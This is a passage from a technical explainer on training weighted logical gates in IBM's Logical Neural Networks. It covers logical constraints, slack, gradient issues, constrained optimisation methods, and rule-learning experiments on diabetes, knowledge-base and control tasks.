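| 0.95 | 18 | 1.06 | 18 × the smaller |

At α = 0.7, the value Jiang and colleagues use to illustrate the gate, a two-input AND can hardly weight one condition more heavily than the other. The reason for using an LNN instead of a t-norm is that it can learn unequal weights, but the weights can differ much only when α is high, and the guarantee then covers fewer inputs.

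### The clash with thresholded features

These constraints are meant for inputs that can be clearly true. TL, the smooth threshold used by Jiang et al. and Lu et al., never rises above 0.73. An AND of three or more conditions needs α above 0.75, so none of its TL inputs can count as true for any patient. The all-true constraint still restricts the weights and bias, but the case it covers never occurs with these inputs.

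The vetoes cause a worse problem, which neither paper mentions and which again follows by direct calculation. Let S be the sum of the shortfalls, Σ(1 − xᵢ), without any weights. The penalties add up to at least mS, and the tightest veto caps the bias at 1 − α + αm. Before clipping, the output is therefore at most

1 − α + m(α − S)

If S is 1 or more, the bracket is zero or negative. Since m is at least 1, the whole expression is then at most 1 − α + α − S = 1 − S, which is also zero or negative. So an AND gate that obeys the constraints outputs 0 for every patient whose shortfalls add up to 1 or more, and these are exactly the patients for whom the plain Łukasiewicz AND outputs 0. Training can change the output only for other patients.

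Each TL input has a shortfall of at least 0.27, so four of them have a total shortfall of at least 1.08. A gate that has four or more TL inputs and obeys the constraints therefore outputs 0 for every possible patient, whatever its weights, bias and truth level. Its gradient is also zero, so ordinary gradient descent has no signal for improving it.

Smaller gates do only a little better. With thresholds of 0.5, TL's ceiling drops to 0.62, and three inputs have a total shortfall of at least 1.13, so a three-input gate also always outputs 0. A two-input gate can output more than 0, but only for readings near the top of the scale. If both features have the same scaled reading, it must exceed 0.85, which under min–max scaling means a glucose of about 170 and a BMI of about 57. Even with both thresholds at 0, the most permissive setting, the gate outputs 0 for a patient with median glucose and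 BMI, because the truth values, 0.38 and 0.29, add up to less than 1.

Lu and colleagues state the strict constraints, apply them to TL features and do not mention slack. Their two most accurate models contain an AND of six conditions and an AND of four. Either the training relaxed these constraints, or both gates returned 0 for all 768 patients and contributed nothing to the predictions.

The combination of TL and the constraints causes the fault. With the steeper sigmoid σ(20(f − θ)), a reading only 0.11 above its threshold has a truth value of 0.9, and the gates work as intended.

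### Slack

Slack lets a gate break a constraint by a learned amount. Jiang and colleagues add one slack quantity to each constraint, except for the rule that weights cannot be negative:

- β − αwᵢ ≤ 1 − α + δᵢ, for each input
- β − (1 − α) Σ wᵢ + Δ ≥ α

The slacks are zero or positive. With slack, the output can be as high as 1 − α + δᵢ when one input is false, and as low as α − Δ when every input is true. The original guarantee holds only when every slack is 0.

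Riegel and colleagues introduced slack for a narrower purpose, to let a weight fall to zero. They relax only the vetoes, with one slack sᵢ for each weight, and add a penalty proportional to sᵢwᵢ to the training error. The product is zero if the gate keeps the veto (sᵢ = 0) or drops the input altogether (wᵢ = 0), and both outcomes are respectable logic. (Their full optimisation problem prints the slack with a minus sign, which would tighten the constraint. Riegel's later slides add it, as intended.)

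Suppose training lowers the BMI weight, w, in the worked gate and leaves everything else unchanged. The gate then needs slack of 1.3 − 0.9w when w is below 1.44, and at 1.44 the veto holds without slack. The penalty is zero at w = 0 and w = 1.44, and peaks at about 0.47 when w is 0.72. It therefore pushes weights below 0.72 towards zero, which removes the BMI condition, and weights above 0.72 towards 1.44, which restores the full veto. At w = 0 the gate becomes "glucose is high", which is still a good rule with one condition.

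Intermediate settings can make a gate's label misleading. With a BMI weight of 0.5 and slack of 0.85, a patient with glucose at 1 and BMI at 0 gets 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, which counts as true even though the patient's BMI is not high at all. The gate is still labelled "glucose is high AND BMI is high", so anyone who reads the rule without checking the slack will expect it to reject this patient.

How often this happens depends on how heavily training penalizes slack. The training error that Jiang and colleagues print contains no such penalty. If they trained with it as printed, the constraints limited only the sign of the weights. Riegel notes that with large slacks the gate is a normal neural network neuron.

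Slack can make a gate with TL inputs output values above 0 again, but it takes a lot of slack. For example, with four conditions weighted 1, α = 0.9 and a bias of 3.2, a patient with truth values of 0.3 on all four, which is typical for TL, gets 3.2 − 2.8 = 0.4 instead of 0. Each veto constraint needs slack of 2.2 to allow this. But a patient with 0.5 on three conditions and 0 on the fourth scores higher, at 0.7, so strength on some conditions makes up for complete failure on another. Any LNN gate is a weighted sum within its linear region. The constraints limit that region to patients who come close to meeting every condition, and heavy slack removes that limit.

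Riegel and colleagues list slack among the drawbacks of the constrained gate because it adds a parameter for every weight, encourages overfitting and makes the model harder to interpret. Their alternative removes the constraints on the bias and fits the output curve to the weights. For an AND gate, the curve plots the output against the weighted sum Σ wᵢxᵢ, with straight lines joining four points. The output is 1 − α at the sum produced when the heaviest input is at the top of the false range and the rest are 1, and α at the sum produced when every input is α. The other two points are the ends of the scale. This version still requires α > n/(n + 1) when the weights are equal, but its weights can fall to zero and its slope never vanishes as long as α is below 1. With four TL inputs at their ceiling, equal weights and α = 0.9, it outputs 0.09. That still counts as false, but patients below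 the ceiling get lower scores instead of the same 0, so the gate can rank them.

The bent curve also gives up part of the guarantee, because only the input with the largest weight is certain to make the AND false whenever it is false itself. With α = 0.9 and weights of 3 for glucose and 1.5 for BMI, a patient with glucose at 1 and BMI at 0.1 gets 0.58, compared with 0.05 from the constrained gate. Riegel and colleagues argue that a low weight should have this effect.

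## Training the weights and thresholds

In each training step, the network scores some patients, a loss function turns the errors into a single number, and every parameter moves a little in the direction that lowers that number. Training repeats this step many times.

For a patient with diabetes, a glucose of 121 and a BMI of 34.9, setting both thresholds to θ = 0.5 and using the steep sigmoid σ(20(f − θ)) gives truth values of 0.9 for "glucose is high" and 0.6 for "BMI is high". The AND gate with β = 1.4 and weights of 3 and 1.5 then gives a score of 0.5. The correct label is 1, so the score should be higher.

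### Loss functions

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For a score p and a label y of 0 or 1, it is

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Only the first term counts for a patient with diabetes, so the loss here is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. It would be 0.11 at a score of 0.9 and 4.6 at a score of 0.01, so the loss is largest for confident errors. Riegel and colleagues suggest the squared error, (p − y)², for yes-or-no predictions. The squared error is 0.25 for this patient and cannot exceed 1.

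Cross-entropy suits a classifier that judges each case separately. When the task is to pick the best of several candidates, only their order matters, and the margin ranking loss measures that directly:

L = max(0, score of wrong candidate − score of right candidate + margin)

With a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.2 when the right candidate scores 0.7 and the wrong one scores 0.4. It falls to 0 once the right candidate leads by 0.5. Sen and colleagues used this loss to fill in missing facts, such as the language of a film. Every training step compared each of 8 true facts with each of 8 false ones, giving 64 pairs. The researchers tried margins from 0.1 to 2. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no lead can reach 2, so with that margin every pair keeps contributing to the gradient however well the model separates it.

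The full LNN adds a third loss, which penalizes contradictions. It is the sum of max(0, L − U) over all neurons, where L and U are a neuron's lower and upper truth bounds. If the rules imply that "diabetes" is at least 0.9 true for a patient whose record caps it at 0.2, that neuron adds 0.7. A classifier with a single truth value per neuron has L = U everywhere, so its penalty is always 0.

Training can remove contradictions without learning good weights. Riegel and colleagues trained a network on eight formulas about friendship, smoking and cancer in a group of eight people. Training removed all 121 of the network's contradictions, even in a run with fixed weights, where it loosened the truth bounds instead. When the weights could change, they all ended between 0.96 and 1.

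### One step for the gate

Inside the linear region, the AND gate's output is β − Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ), and its slopes are

- ∂p/∂β = 1
- ∂p/∂wᵢ = −(1 − xᵢ)
- ∂p/∂xᵢ = wᵢ

For an OR gate, the derivatives with respect to the bias and the weight become −1 and xᵢ, and the derivative with respect to the input stays the same. In an AND gate, the size of a weight's gradient is how far its input falls below 1, so a fully true input gives its weight no gradient. As Riegel and colleagues note, if all the inputs are true and the output should be false, only the bias can correct the gate.

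The chain rule multiplies these slopes by the slope of the loss, which for a patient with diabetes is −1/p, here −2. Each parameter then moves by the learning rate, 0.1, times its own slope, in the direction that reduces the loss.

| Parameter | Slope of output | Slope of loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1 | −2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Glucose weight | −0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 2.98 |
| BMI weight | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.42 |

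With the same truth values, the patient's score rises from 0.5 to 0.73, but the gate is no longer a proper AND. At a truth level of α = 0.9, the BMI veto requires β − 0.9w to be at most 0.1, where w is the BMI weight, and it is now 1.6 − 1.278 = 0.32. A patient with glucose at 1 and BMI at 0.1 used to score 0.05, which counts as false, but now scores 0.32, which is above the 0.1 limit for false.

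When a patient with diabetes scores too low, the training step raises the bias and lowers the weights, which weakens the vetoes. When a healthy patient scores too high, the step lowers the bias and raises the weights, which works against the all-true constraint. Ordinary training therefore keeps pushing the gate towards one limit or the other.

### The same step for the thresholds

The gradient also passes through the gate to the thresholds. The slope of the loss with respect to each truth value x is −2 times the weight, which is −6 for glucose and −3 for BMI. The slope of the steep sigmoid with respect to θ is −20x(1 − x), which is −1.8 for glucose and −4.8 for BMI. Multiplying the two slopes gives gradients of 10.8 and 14.4, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the thresholds would fall by 1.08 and 1.44, to far below 0.

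Setting θ = σ(γ) and training γ prevents this. At θ = 0.5 it divides the slopes by 4, and one step lowers the thresholds to 0.43 and 0.41. A single patient still moves the glucose cut-off from 99.5 to 86 and the BMI cut-off from 33.6 to 27.6. If the same step also updates the weights and bias, the patient's score jumps from 0.5 to the maximum of 1. Averaging the gradient over many patients reduces such jumps, because the gradients from healthy patients near the cut-off have the opposite sign. A smaller learning rate for the thresholds also helps.

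TL, the very smooth threshold function in the published diabetes models, has the opposite problem, because its threshold may finish training close to where it started. At a similar glucose reading, its slope in γ is about −0.04, compared with −0.45 for the steep sigmoid, so the same gradient from the gate moves its threshold about a tenth as far.

### Clipped outputs

This assumes the gate's output is in the linear region. When the gate clips its output to 0 or 1, small changes in the parameters don't affect the output, so every slope is 0. The gradients for the thresholds behind the gate are also 0, because the chain rule multiplies their slopes by 0.

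Clipping is common. If truth values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worked gate would clip 78% of patients to 0 and 2% to 1, leaving 20% with a gradient. (The linear region covers total penalties from 0.4 to 1.4, and its area in the unit square is (1.4² − 0.4²)/9 = 0.2.)

Cross-entropy makes matters worse for two kinds of patient that are common in real data. The first has diabetes and fully high glucose, but a BMI that is not high at all. The gate computes 1.4 − 1.5 and clips it to 0, so the loss is −ln 0, which is infinite. Multiplying the infinite slope of the loss by the zero slope of the gate gives an undefined number, which can make every parameter undefined at the next update. The same happens with the second kind, a healthy patient who fully meets every condition. The constraints force β above 1 whenever α is below 1, so the gate always gives that patient exactly 1.

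The quick fix is to keep the score slightly away from 0 and 1 when calculating the loss. With a margin of one millionth, the loss is 13.8 instead of infinite. But the gradient through the clipped gate is still 0, so the gate's worst errors don't change its weights or threshold.

Riegel and colleagues propose gradient-transparent clamping, which clips the output but calculates the gradient as if there were no clipping. The slope is then always 1 for the bias and −(1 − xᵢ) for each weight. For a patient with diabetes whose truth values are 0.3 and 0.6, the example gate computes −1.3 and outputs 0. With the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, each step raises the unclipped value by 0.33, so the output rises above 0 after the fourth step. Ordinary clipping would leave it at 0 forever. The drawback is that improvements predicted from the gradient do not appear for several steps, or at all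 if something else reverses the change in the meantime. The method also does not address the logical constraints.

### Projection and Frank–Wolfe

The simplest way to enforce the constraints is projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the parameters to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. The training loop in IBM's *Source code for lnn.model* (2023) has this form, projecting the parameters after every update.

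The Frank–Wolfe method, which Riegel and colleagues suggest, stays within the allowed region at every step. It replaces the loss with a linear approximation and finds the allowed point where that approximation is lowest, which is always a corner of the region. It then moves part of the way towards that corner. The constraints are linear, so every point on the line between two allowed points is also allowed.

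The table shows direct calculations of one step of several methods on the same gate and patient, with the truth values held at 0.9 and 0.6. The scores can't be used to rank the methods, because their step sizes aren't comparable.

| Method | β | Glucose weight | BMI weight | BMI veto (at most 0.1) | Patient's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.40 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
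| Ordinary step | 1.60 | 2.98 | 1.42 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Projection | 1.48 | 2.98 | 1.53 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 1.63 | 3.10 | 1.75 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Vertices and rays | 1.41 | 2.59 | 1.46 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

Projection undoes most of the improvement. The BMI weight ends higher than it began, even though the gradient step alone would have lowered it, because the veto constraint requires a higher weight when the bias is higher.

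Frank–Wolfe also needs a cap on the weights, because the allowed region is unbounded. For this patient, the approximate loss keeps falling as the bias and both weights grow together, so there is no lowest corner to move towards. The calculation in the table caps each weight at 4, which puts the corner at β = 3.7 with both weights at 4, and moves a tenth of the way there. A different cap would give a different step. Training also requires solving a small optimisation problem for each gate at every update. Riegel and colleagues list this extra computation among the drawbacks of constrained gates, especially when every weight has its own slack.

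### The tailored activation function

Riegel and colleagues call their bent output curve the tailored activation function. It does away with the constraints because it adjusts whenever the weights do. Write W for the sum of the weights, M for the largest and Σ wᵢxᵢ for the weighted sum. The four points for an AND gate are then:

| Inputs | Weighted sum | Output | With weights 3 and 1.5, α = 0.9 |
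|---|---|---|---|
| All are 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| The heaviest is 1 − α, the rest are 1 | W − αM | 1 − α | (1.8, 0.1) |
| All are α | αW | α | (4.05, 0.9) |
| All are 1 | W | 1 | (4.5, 1) |

The patient with truth values of 0.9 and 0.6 has a weighted sum of 3.6 and a score of 0.74. An ordinary gradient step changes the weights to 3.008 and 1.485 and the score to 0.742. Every step preserves the AND, because the curve still passes through the two middle points for the new weights. The patient with truth values of 0.3 and 0.6, whose score was stuck at 0, now has a score of 0.1 and a loss of 2.3. Cross-entropy is infinite only for a patient with diabetes who has 0 on every condition, or a patient without diabetes who has 1 on every condition.

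Only the ratio of the weights matters in this gate, since doubling them all stretches the curve to match. Riegel and colleagues therefore divide the weights by the largest, so that it equals 1. They also drop the bias, because the curve makes it redundant. This leaves fewer numbers to learn and explain, but it limits the shapes the gate can take, and they accept a slight loss of performance. The guarantee is weaker too, because only the input with the largest weight can still fully block a true output on its own.

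If α is so low that the two middle points of the curve meet, the formula divides by zero, and the software may return undefined gradients without raising an error. If every weight falls to 0 during training, an AND gate outputs true for every input. A logistic version of the curve never quite reaches 0 or 1, so it keeps every loss finite, but it cannot work at α = 1.

### Building parameters from vertices and rays

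Sen and colleagues keep the original gate and rewrite its parameters so that they always satisfy the constraints. They use the theorem that every point in a region defined by linear inequalities is a weighted average of the region's corners (vertices) plus non-negative amounts of certain directions (rays). A standard procedure, the double description method, computes the vertices and rays before training.

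For two inputs and α = 0.9 there is one vertex and there are three rays. Written as (β, w₁, w₂), every allowed gate is

(1.129, 1.143, 1.143) + a(0.9, 1, 1) + b(0.9, 1, 8) + c(0.9, 8, 1)

with a, b and c at least 0. The worked gate has a = 0.071, b = 0.008 and c = 0.222. Raising a makes the gate sharper: before clipping, the output rises for patients whose shortfalls add up to less than 0.9 and falls for those with a larger total. Raising b mostly adds weight to the second input, and raising c mostly adds weight to the first. Training adjusts three unrestricted numbers and replaces any negative one with 0 to get a, b and c. (With several vertices it would also learn their shares, using the softmax function to make them positive and add up to 1.) Ordinary gradient descent then works unchanged, and the constraints hold exactly at every step.

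An AND gate with n inputs has one vertex and n + 1 rays for any usable α, so the method takes almost no extra computation. More complicated regions can have far more rays. The method does not allow slack, so no weight can fall to 0, and α has to stay fixed because the vertex and rays depend on it.

Replacing negative numbers with 0 can also permanently stop a parameter from learning, which is a less obvious problem. For the example patient, the slopes of the loss in a, b and c are −0.8, 4.8 and 0.6. At a learning rate of 0.1, b's underlying number drops from 0.008 to −0.47, so b becomes 0. The replacement function is flat below 0, so b gets no further gradient and ordinary gradient descent can never make it positive again. Without b, the formula gives the second weight as 1.143 + a + c and the first as 1.143 + a + 8c. An update on a single patient has therefore permanently prevented BMI from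 outweighing glucose. Using a smooth function that is always positive, such as ln(1 + eᶻ), would avoid this. Sen and colleagues do not discuss the problem, but it follows directly from their formulas.

The method trains well in practice. In a task that required moving across a grid to a target, it learned nearly perfect rules from 20 training grids, while a system using the product t-norm needed many more. The two systems also differed in how they selected conditions, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the training method.

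### Primal–dual training

In *Training Logical Neural Networks By Primal–Dual Methods For Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Lu, Khan and colleagues at IBM (2021) let the parameters violate the constraints during training but penalize each violation. Every constraint has a multiplier that sets the size of its penalty. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss plus the multiplier times the violation, then raises the multiplier if the constraint is still violated or lowers it towards 0 if the constraint holds. "Primal" refers to the parameters and "dual" to the multipliers.

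In the worked example, the ordinary training step left the BMI veto violated by 0.22. A penalty multiplier that starts at 0 and rises by the size of each violation would then be 0.22. This is too small to reverse the next step for the same patient, which increases the violation to 0.37 and so raises the multiplier to 0.59. The multiplier keeps rising until the penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy. The gate can therefore violate its logical constraints for much of training, and whether the final gate satisfies them depends on when training stops.

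The team derives how fast the method approaches a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, where the constraints hold and no small permitted change gives a first-order improvement in the loss. A better solution may exist further away. The team also argues that projected gradient descent cannot easily enforce the constraints. Projection repaired the gate above easily because that calculation kept α fixed. If training adjusts α too, the constraints contain products such as αw, so the allowed region is no longer convex and finding the nearest allowed point becomes hard.

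*Training LNNs by Prime-Dual Methods for NSR* (Chen, Sambidi and Noronha, 2022) tests primal–dual training on a toy problem and, as its main test, on the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 questions. On the toy problem, the chosen primal–dual method converged much faster than an alternative, which diverged when its steps were large. On the voting records, the primal–dual runs and projected gradient descent reached similar losses, but projected gradient descent ended with logical inconsistencies. The primal–dual runs oscillated during training but violated the constraints less. The best run also learned α.

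This is decent evidence that a more logical gate doesn't have to fit the data worse, though it comes from only one dataset. The success of a learned α is harder to judge because a higher α generally loosens the constraints, so training can reduce violations by raising α instead of improving the gate. Votes are already yes or no, so the test provides little evidence about training thresholds at the same time.

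### Starting values and the truth level

The vertex is a sensible starting point for a constrained gate because it satisfies the constraints, treats all conditions equally, and clips fewer patients than most allowed gates. With evenly spread truth values, a two-input gate at the vertex for α = 0.9 has a nonzero gradient for 48% of patients, compared with 20% for the worked gate. The plain Łukasiewicz AND is a worse starting point because it violates the constraints.

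With vertices and rays, the underlying numbers should start slightly above 0. If they started at random values centred on 0, a common default in neural networks, each ray would have an even chance of being dead from the start, and one in eight two-input gates would have no trainable parameters.

A constrained AND outputs 0 for any patient whose shortfalls add up to 1 or more, whatever the starting weights. Only the thresholds can bring these patients into the linear region. More of them enter it if each θ starts low in its feature's range and the sigmoid starts gentle and is sharpened later.

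The advice on α depends on the gate. In a constrained gate, a low α leaves less to learn because the weights cannot differ much. For the tailored activation function, Riegel and colleagues recommend a low α when the data are more trustworthy than the rules, for instance when a machine generated the rules, and α = 1 when the rules must not change, as in some regulated settings. With two equal weights of 1, lowering α from 0.95 to 0.7 raises the curve's slope in the false range from 0.05 to 0.23, so wrong rules change faster. It also raises the slope in the middle from about 1 to 4, which leaves only a narrow band between false and true.

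If the whole network shares one α, its minimum is n/(n + 1), where n is the largest number of inputs to any gate. A practical approach is to try a few values above that minimum and compare them on validation data, checking the learned rules as well as the accuracy.

### Noticing a stuck gate

A gate whose output is clipped for every patient can go unnoticed when the classifier as a whole works. If an OR combines three rules and one always outputs 0, the other two still make predictions. The printed model also includes the constant rule, with weights that look plausible but are just its starting values.

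The most direct check is to record each gate's value before clipping and count the patients whose values fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A good gate can have a high count because it correctly gives many patients a 0. Clipping is a problem when it gives patients the wrong answer, because the gate cannot learn from them. If a gate clips every patient, its gradients will all be 0 and training will leave its parameters unchanged. Another test is to replace the gate's output with a constant and see whether any prediction changes.

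### IBM's software

IBM publishes an open-source LNN library in Python. Its documentation, *LNN Module*, covers AND, OR, NOT, implication and the "for all" and "there exists" operators of the full system. It lists four ready-made losses: one for matching labels, one for contradictions, one for the logical constraints and one for reducing uncertainty in the bounds. It has no separate entry for cross-entropy or margin ranking. The documentation describes custom losses as not implemented, but the source code accepts them, so a user can add either.

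By default, the library trains for 300 updates at a learning rate of 0.05, using the Adam optimiser, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. Before each update, it repeats inference until the bounds settle, although a one-pass classifier does not need this repetition. It can print every parameter and gradient, which helps find stuck gates. If the loss is not connected to any trainable parameter, the training loop ends without an error message. If the loss history has far fewer than 300 entries, either this happened or the loss reached practically 0.

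The library takes truth values as input, not raw measurements, so anyone who wants to learn thresholds along with the gates has to write the code for learning thresholds separately.

Development of IBM's LNN library appears to have stopped. RepositoryStats' *IBM / LNN* (2025) lists 109 changes to the code by January 2025, the last about a year earlier, and 21 open issues. IBM's installation notes specify Python 3.9, which stopped receiving security updates in October 2025. A separate package, JLNN, uses JAX, a newer library for numerical computing, and runs on Python 3.11 or later (JLNN's *Installation*). Its loss functions include penalties for contradictions and for wide bounds (JLNN's *Logical Loss Functions*). For a small classifier, though, the weighted gates take only a few lines of code in any library that computes gradients.

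## Where the rules come from

Learning a rule can mean fitting the numbers in a rule that somebody has already written, or finding out which conditions belong in it. The gates and training methods described so far do only the first. For example, an LNN with an AND gate for glucose and BMI can learn to give glucose more weight, but it cannot learn that age also matters.

### Rules written by experts

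A written rule determines which features the network can use, because the network has no neuron for a condition the rule leaves out. It also determines which conditions share an AND gate and which are alternatives under an OR. Finally, it fixes the direction of each condition's effect, because weights cannot be negative.

Training can still change the thresholds, weights and biases. In all five of Lu and colleagues' diabetes models, the rules came first and training then set these values. Training can also delete a condition, but only if the gate has slack or uses the tailored activation function.

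In Graf and Emami's example, training can reduce the rule "cold AND rainy" to "cold" if rain turns out to be irrelevant. They describe a popular strategy of putting every feature into the rule with equal weights and letting training remove the useless ones. The expert then only needs to know which features might matter, but a constrained AND gate can take at most eight conditions at α = 0.9.

### Templates with open slots

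A rule template can also leave some conditions open. For diabetes, it might be "IF [slot 1] AND [slot 2], THEN diabetes", where slot 1 can hold "glucose is high" or "insulin is high", and slot 2 can hold "BMI is high" or "age is high". Sen and colleagues define a template as a tree in which each leaf is a slot with a list of candidate predicates and each inner node is an AND, OR or NOT. Training fills the slots and sets the gates' parameters at the same time.

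Picking one candidate from a list is an all-or-nothing choice, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Each slot therefore starts as a mixture of all its candidates. NeuralLP, an earlier rule learner, mixes them by attention, which multiplies each candidate's truth value by a weight and adds up the results. Sen and colleagues object that attention can leave most candidates with a non-zero weight, so nobody can say which predicate the slot contains. Their alternative is the LNN-pred operator:

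slot = 1 − max(0, min(1, β − Σ wᵢxᵢ))

This is the OR gate's formula without the logical constraints, so weights can fall to 0, though they still cannot be negative. With a bias of 1, a weight of 1 on "glucose is high" and a weight of 0 on "insulin is high", the slot outputs the truth value of "glucose is high". With a bias of 0, the slot outputs 1 for every patient, which effectively deletes the condition even though the AND gate above cannot give the slot a weight of 0.

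Sen and colleagues suggest that the clipping encourages sparse weights. This is plausible because once one candidate raises the slot's output to 1, the other candidates get no gradient from that patient. But the formula does not penalize a second non-zero weight. If glucose and insulin rise and fall together, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the data about as well as 1 and 0, and the slot can then no longer be read as either "glucose is high" or "insulin is high".

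### The 2021 experiments

The grid task that Sen and colleagues used to test their training method also tests open slots. An agent has to reach a target on a 5×5 grid without stepping on obstacles, and it learns one rule for each direction of movement. The first slot has eight candidates (an obstacle lies immediately to the north, south, east or west, and the four negations). The second has eight similar candidates about the direction of the target. The agent gains 1 point for a step towards the target, loses 1 for a step away and loses 2 for a step onto an obstacle.

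Roughly 20 grids with 3 obstacles each were enough to learn nearly perfect rules, which were tested on 50 grids with 12 obstacles each. In the rule for going south, each slot ended with a single non-zero weight, so the rule reads cleanly as "the target is to the south AND there is no obstacle immediately to the south". The problem is easy, though, because two slots with eight candidates each allow only 64 rules per direction, and a program could try them all.

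Knowledge base completion involves a much larger search. A knowledge base stores facts as links between two things, such as a film and its country. The task is to fill in a missing link, such as the film's language, by ranking the possible answers. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank. A correct answer earns 1 in first place, 1/2 in second, 1/3 in third and so on, and the score is the average over all queries.

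Sen and colleagues compared the LNN with four rule learners of the time (NeuralLP, DRUM, CTP and RNNLogic) on four standard datasets. Kinship covers family relations, UMLS covers medical concepts, WN18RR covers relations between words, and FB15K-237 contains 272,115 general facts. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | NeuralLP | DRUM | CTP | RNNLogic | LNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
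| Kinship | 48.8 | 40.0 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 81.9 |
| UMLS | 55.3 | 61.8 | 80.1 | 71.0 | 90.0 |
| WN18RR | 33.7 | 34.8 | – | 45.5 | 47.3 |
| FB15K-237 | 17.4 | 17.5 | – | 28.8 | 30.7 |

CTP could not handle the two larger datasets. Sen and colleagues could not get RNNLogic's code to run on them either, so its scores there come from the RNNLogic paper. In relative terms, the LNN beats the best rival by 16.5% and 12.4% on the small datasets and by 4% and 6.6% on the large ones.

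The LNN in this table treats every possible path through the knowledge base, such as "nationality, then language spoken there", as a complete candidate rule, and a single LNN-pred learns the weights of the paths. Sen and colleagues chose this design because it works better than filling the slots of a chain one at a time. The model has no AND gate, so its scores are good evidence for LNN-pred as a way to weight many candidate rules, but almost no evidence about the weighted AND.

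Some of the learned rules look more sensible than others. One infers a film's language from its country. Another infers where a film was released from where a member of its crew got married. That rule may well improve the ranking, since crew members often marry in the country where they work, but no expert would have written it. On a small geography dataset whose true rules are known, the LNN learned rules that closely matched them. It scored about as well as other systems there, though slightly below the best on the two harder tasks.

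These scores compare the LNN with its 2021 rivals and do not show where it would rank today. IBM researchers have since tried a different design. Carrow and colleagues, including three members of the original LNN team, write that the LNN "lacks a method for logic induction from data" and cannot use graphics processors. The first criticism is a little too strong for LNN-pred, which does choose predicates, but a person still has to decide how many slots a template has and how the gates connect them.

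### LNNs as controllers

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a way of choosing actions, from rewards or costs instead of labelled cases. Graf and Emami studied interpretable policies for heating and cooling buildings. Their most realistic test, in a detailed simulator of a house, compared a hand-written rule with an ordinary neural network and with decision trees trained by gradient descent. It did not include LNNs. The hand-written rule cooled the house before electricity became expensive and let it warm up while prices were high. This rule had the lowest costs overall, although it did badly in cool months, when it chilled a house that needed no cooling.

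The LNNs appeared in two much smaller demonstrations. In one, the task was to learn what an unknown switch does. The network was given all four combinations of "cold" and an irrelevant condition, "red", and learned that the switch has an effect only on cold days. A planning program then used that rule to determine that the way to warm a cold house was to pull the switch.

The other was the simulated air conditioner on which Graf and Emami tried gradual sharpening. In a harder version, where power was expensive early in the run, the template was "(hot AND power is cheap) OR (decoy 1 AND decoy 2)". Training reduced it to "hot AND power is cheap". The controller then paused the cooling while power was expensive, which was the best possible policy.

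The weights almost always ended at 0 or 1, so the rules can be read as ordinary Boolean logic. (A weight of 0 breaks the strict constraints, so the gates must have used looser ones.) But in both demonstrations, the template already contained the right answer. Graf and Emami caution that noisy and incomplete data might not produce weights of 0 or 1 so consistently.

They also describe several practical difficulties. Somebody has to define each predicate by hand, such as "cold" for an indoor temperature below a chosen value. The air conditioner demonstration needed a simulator that gradients can pass through, and few real simulators allow that. Considering every possible rule makes the search grow exponentially. Asking experts to list all the knowledge a controller needs is not an easy alternative, because that labour was a well-known weakness of the expert systems of earlier decades.

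### Swapping conditions during training

The Neural Reasoning Networks of Carrow and colleagues start without any written rules. Layers of AND gates alternate with layers of OR gates, and each gate begins with a few randomly chosen inputs. Gradient descent trains the weights. If the results don't improve for a set number of passes through the data, the program replaces low-weight conditions with new ones.

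A bandit algorithm chooses the replacements, balancing options that have worked well against options it has hardly tried. It begins with a statistical measure of how closely each feature is related to the class, then updates its preferences as training goes on. If it picks a feature the network already uses, the new weight starts with the opposite sign. The network can then combine "above 20" with "NOT above 30" to form a range.

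Unlike the LNN's gates, these gates treat negative weights as NOT, usually have a bias fixed at 1, and have no logical constraints. An "AND" in such a network can therefore be very lenient. With two weights of 0.3, it outputs 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4 when both conditions are completely false, whereas a constrained LNN gate at α = 0.9 could output at most 0.1.

On 22 public tabular datasets, the networks averaged 0.980 times the AUC of a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), with only about 1,000 parameters. A method that searches directly for Boolean rules reached 0.913. Neural additive models, which are transparent but do not use logic, reached 1.028 and won on 20 of the 22 datasets.

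Explanations of single predictions contained 14.8 conditions on average, even after a program had simplified them. One explanation of a Californian house price requires the average number of bedrooms to be between 1.053 and 1.114. Carrow and colleagues did not test whether people find such explanations useful.

### Rounding the weights after training

The Neural Logic Networks of Perreault and colleagues begin with 128 random rules. Each rule is an AND over all the features, and an OR combines the rules for each class. The size of a weight is the probability that a condition belongs in the rule, or that its negation does if the weight is negative. After each pass through the data, the program substitutes new random rules for those that have stopped contributing.

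When training ends, the program rounds the weights one at a time, setting each to 0 (condition left out) or to 1 (condition fully in, or −1 for a negation), whichever gives the lower error. In Perreault and colleagues' example, a rule with weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy" might become "ball AND NOT green". The program then retrains the cut-offs, prunes conditions that don't help, and sets each rule's bias to the share of the cases it covers that belong to the class. A bias of 0.9 on a diabetes rule would mean that 90% of the patients it covers have diabetes.

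A finished rule of this kind is easier to read than an LNN's because each condition is either included or left out. However, it cannot give glucose twice the weight of BMI.

Perreault and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, two of which are versions of the same dataset. They mainly compared it with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), a network of similar gates that adds up weighted votes from its rules at the end.

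| Dataset | F1 | Rules | Conditions per rule | RRL's F1 | RRL's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 8 | 3 | 100 | 314 |
| Chess endgame | 99.3 | 9 | 5.6 | 99.5 | 462 |
| MONK-2 (artificial) | 79.2 | 19 | 5.7 | 95.3 | 101 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 7 | 2.5 | 98.9 | 35 |
| Wine | 94.4 | 29 | 5.5 | 95.6 | 39 |
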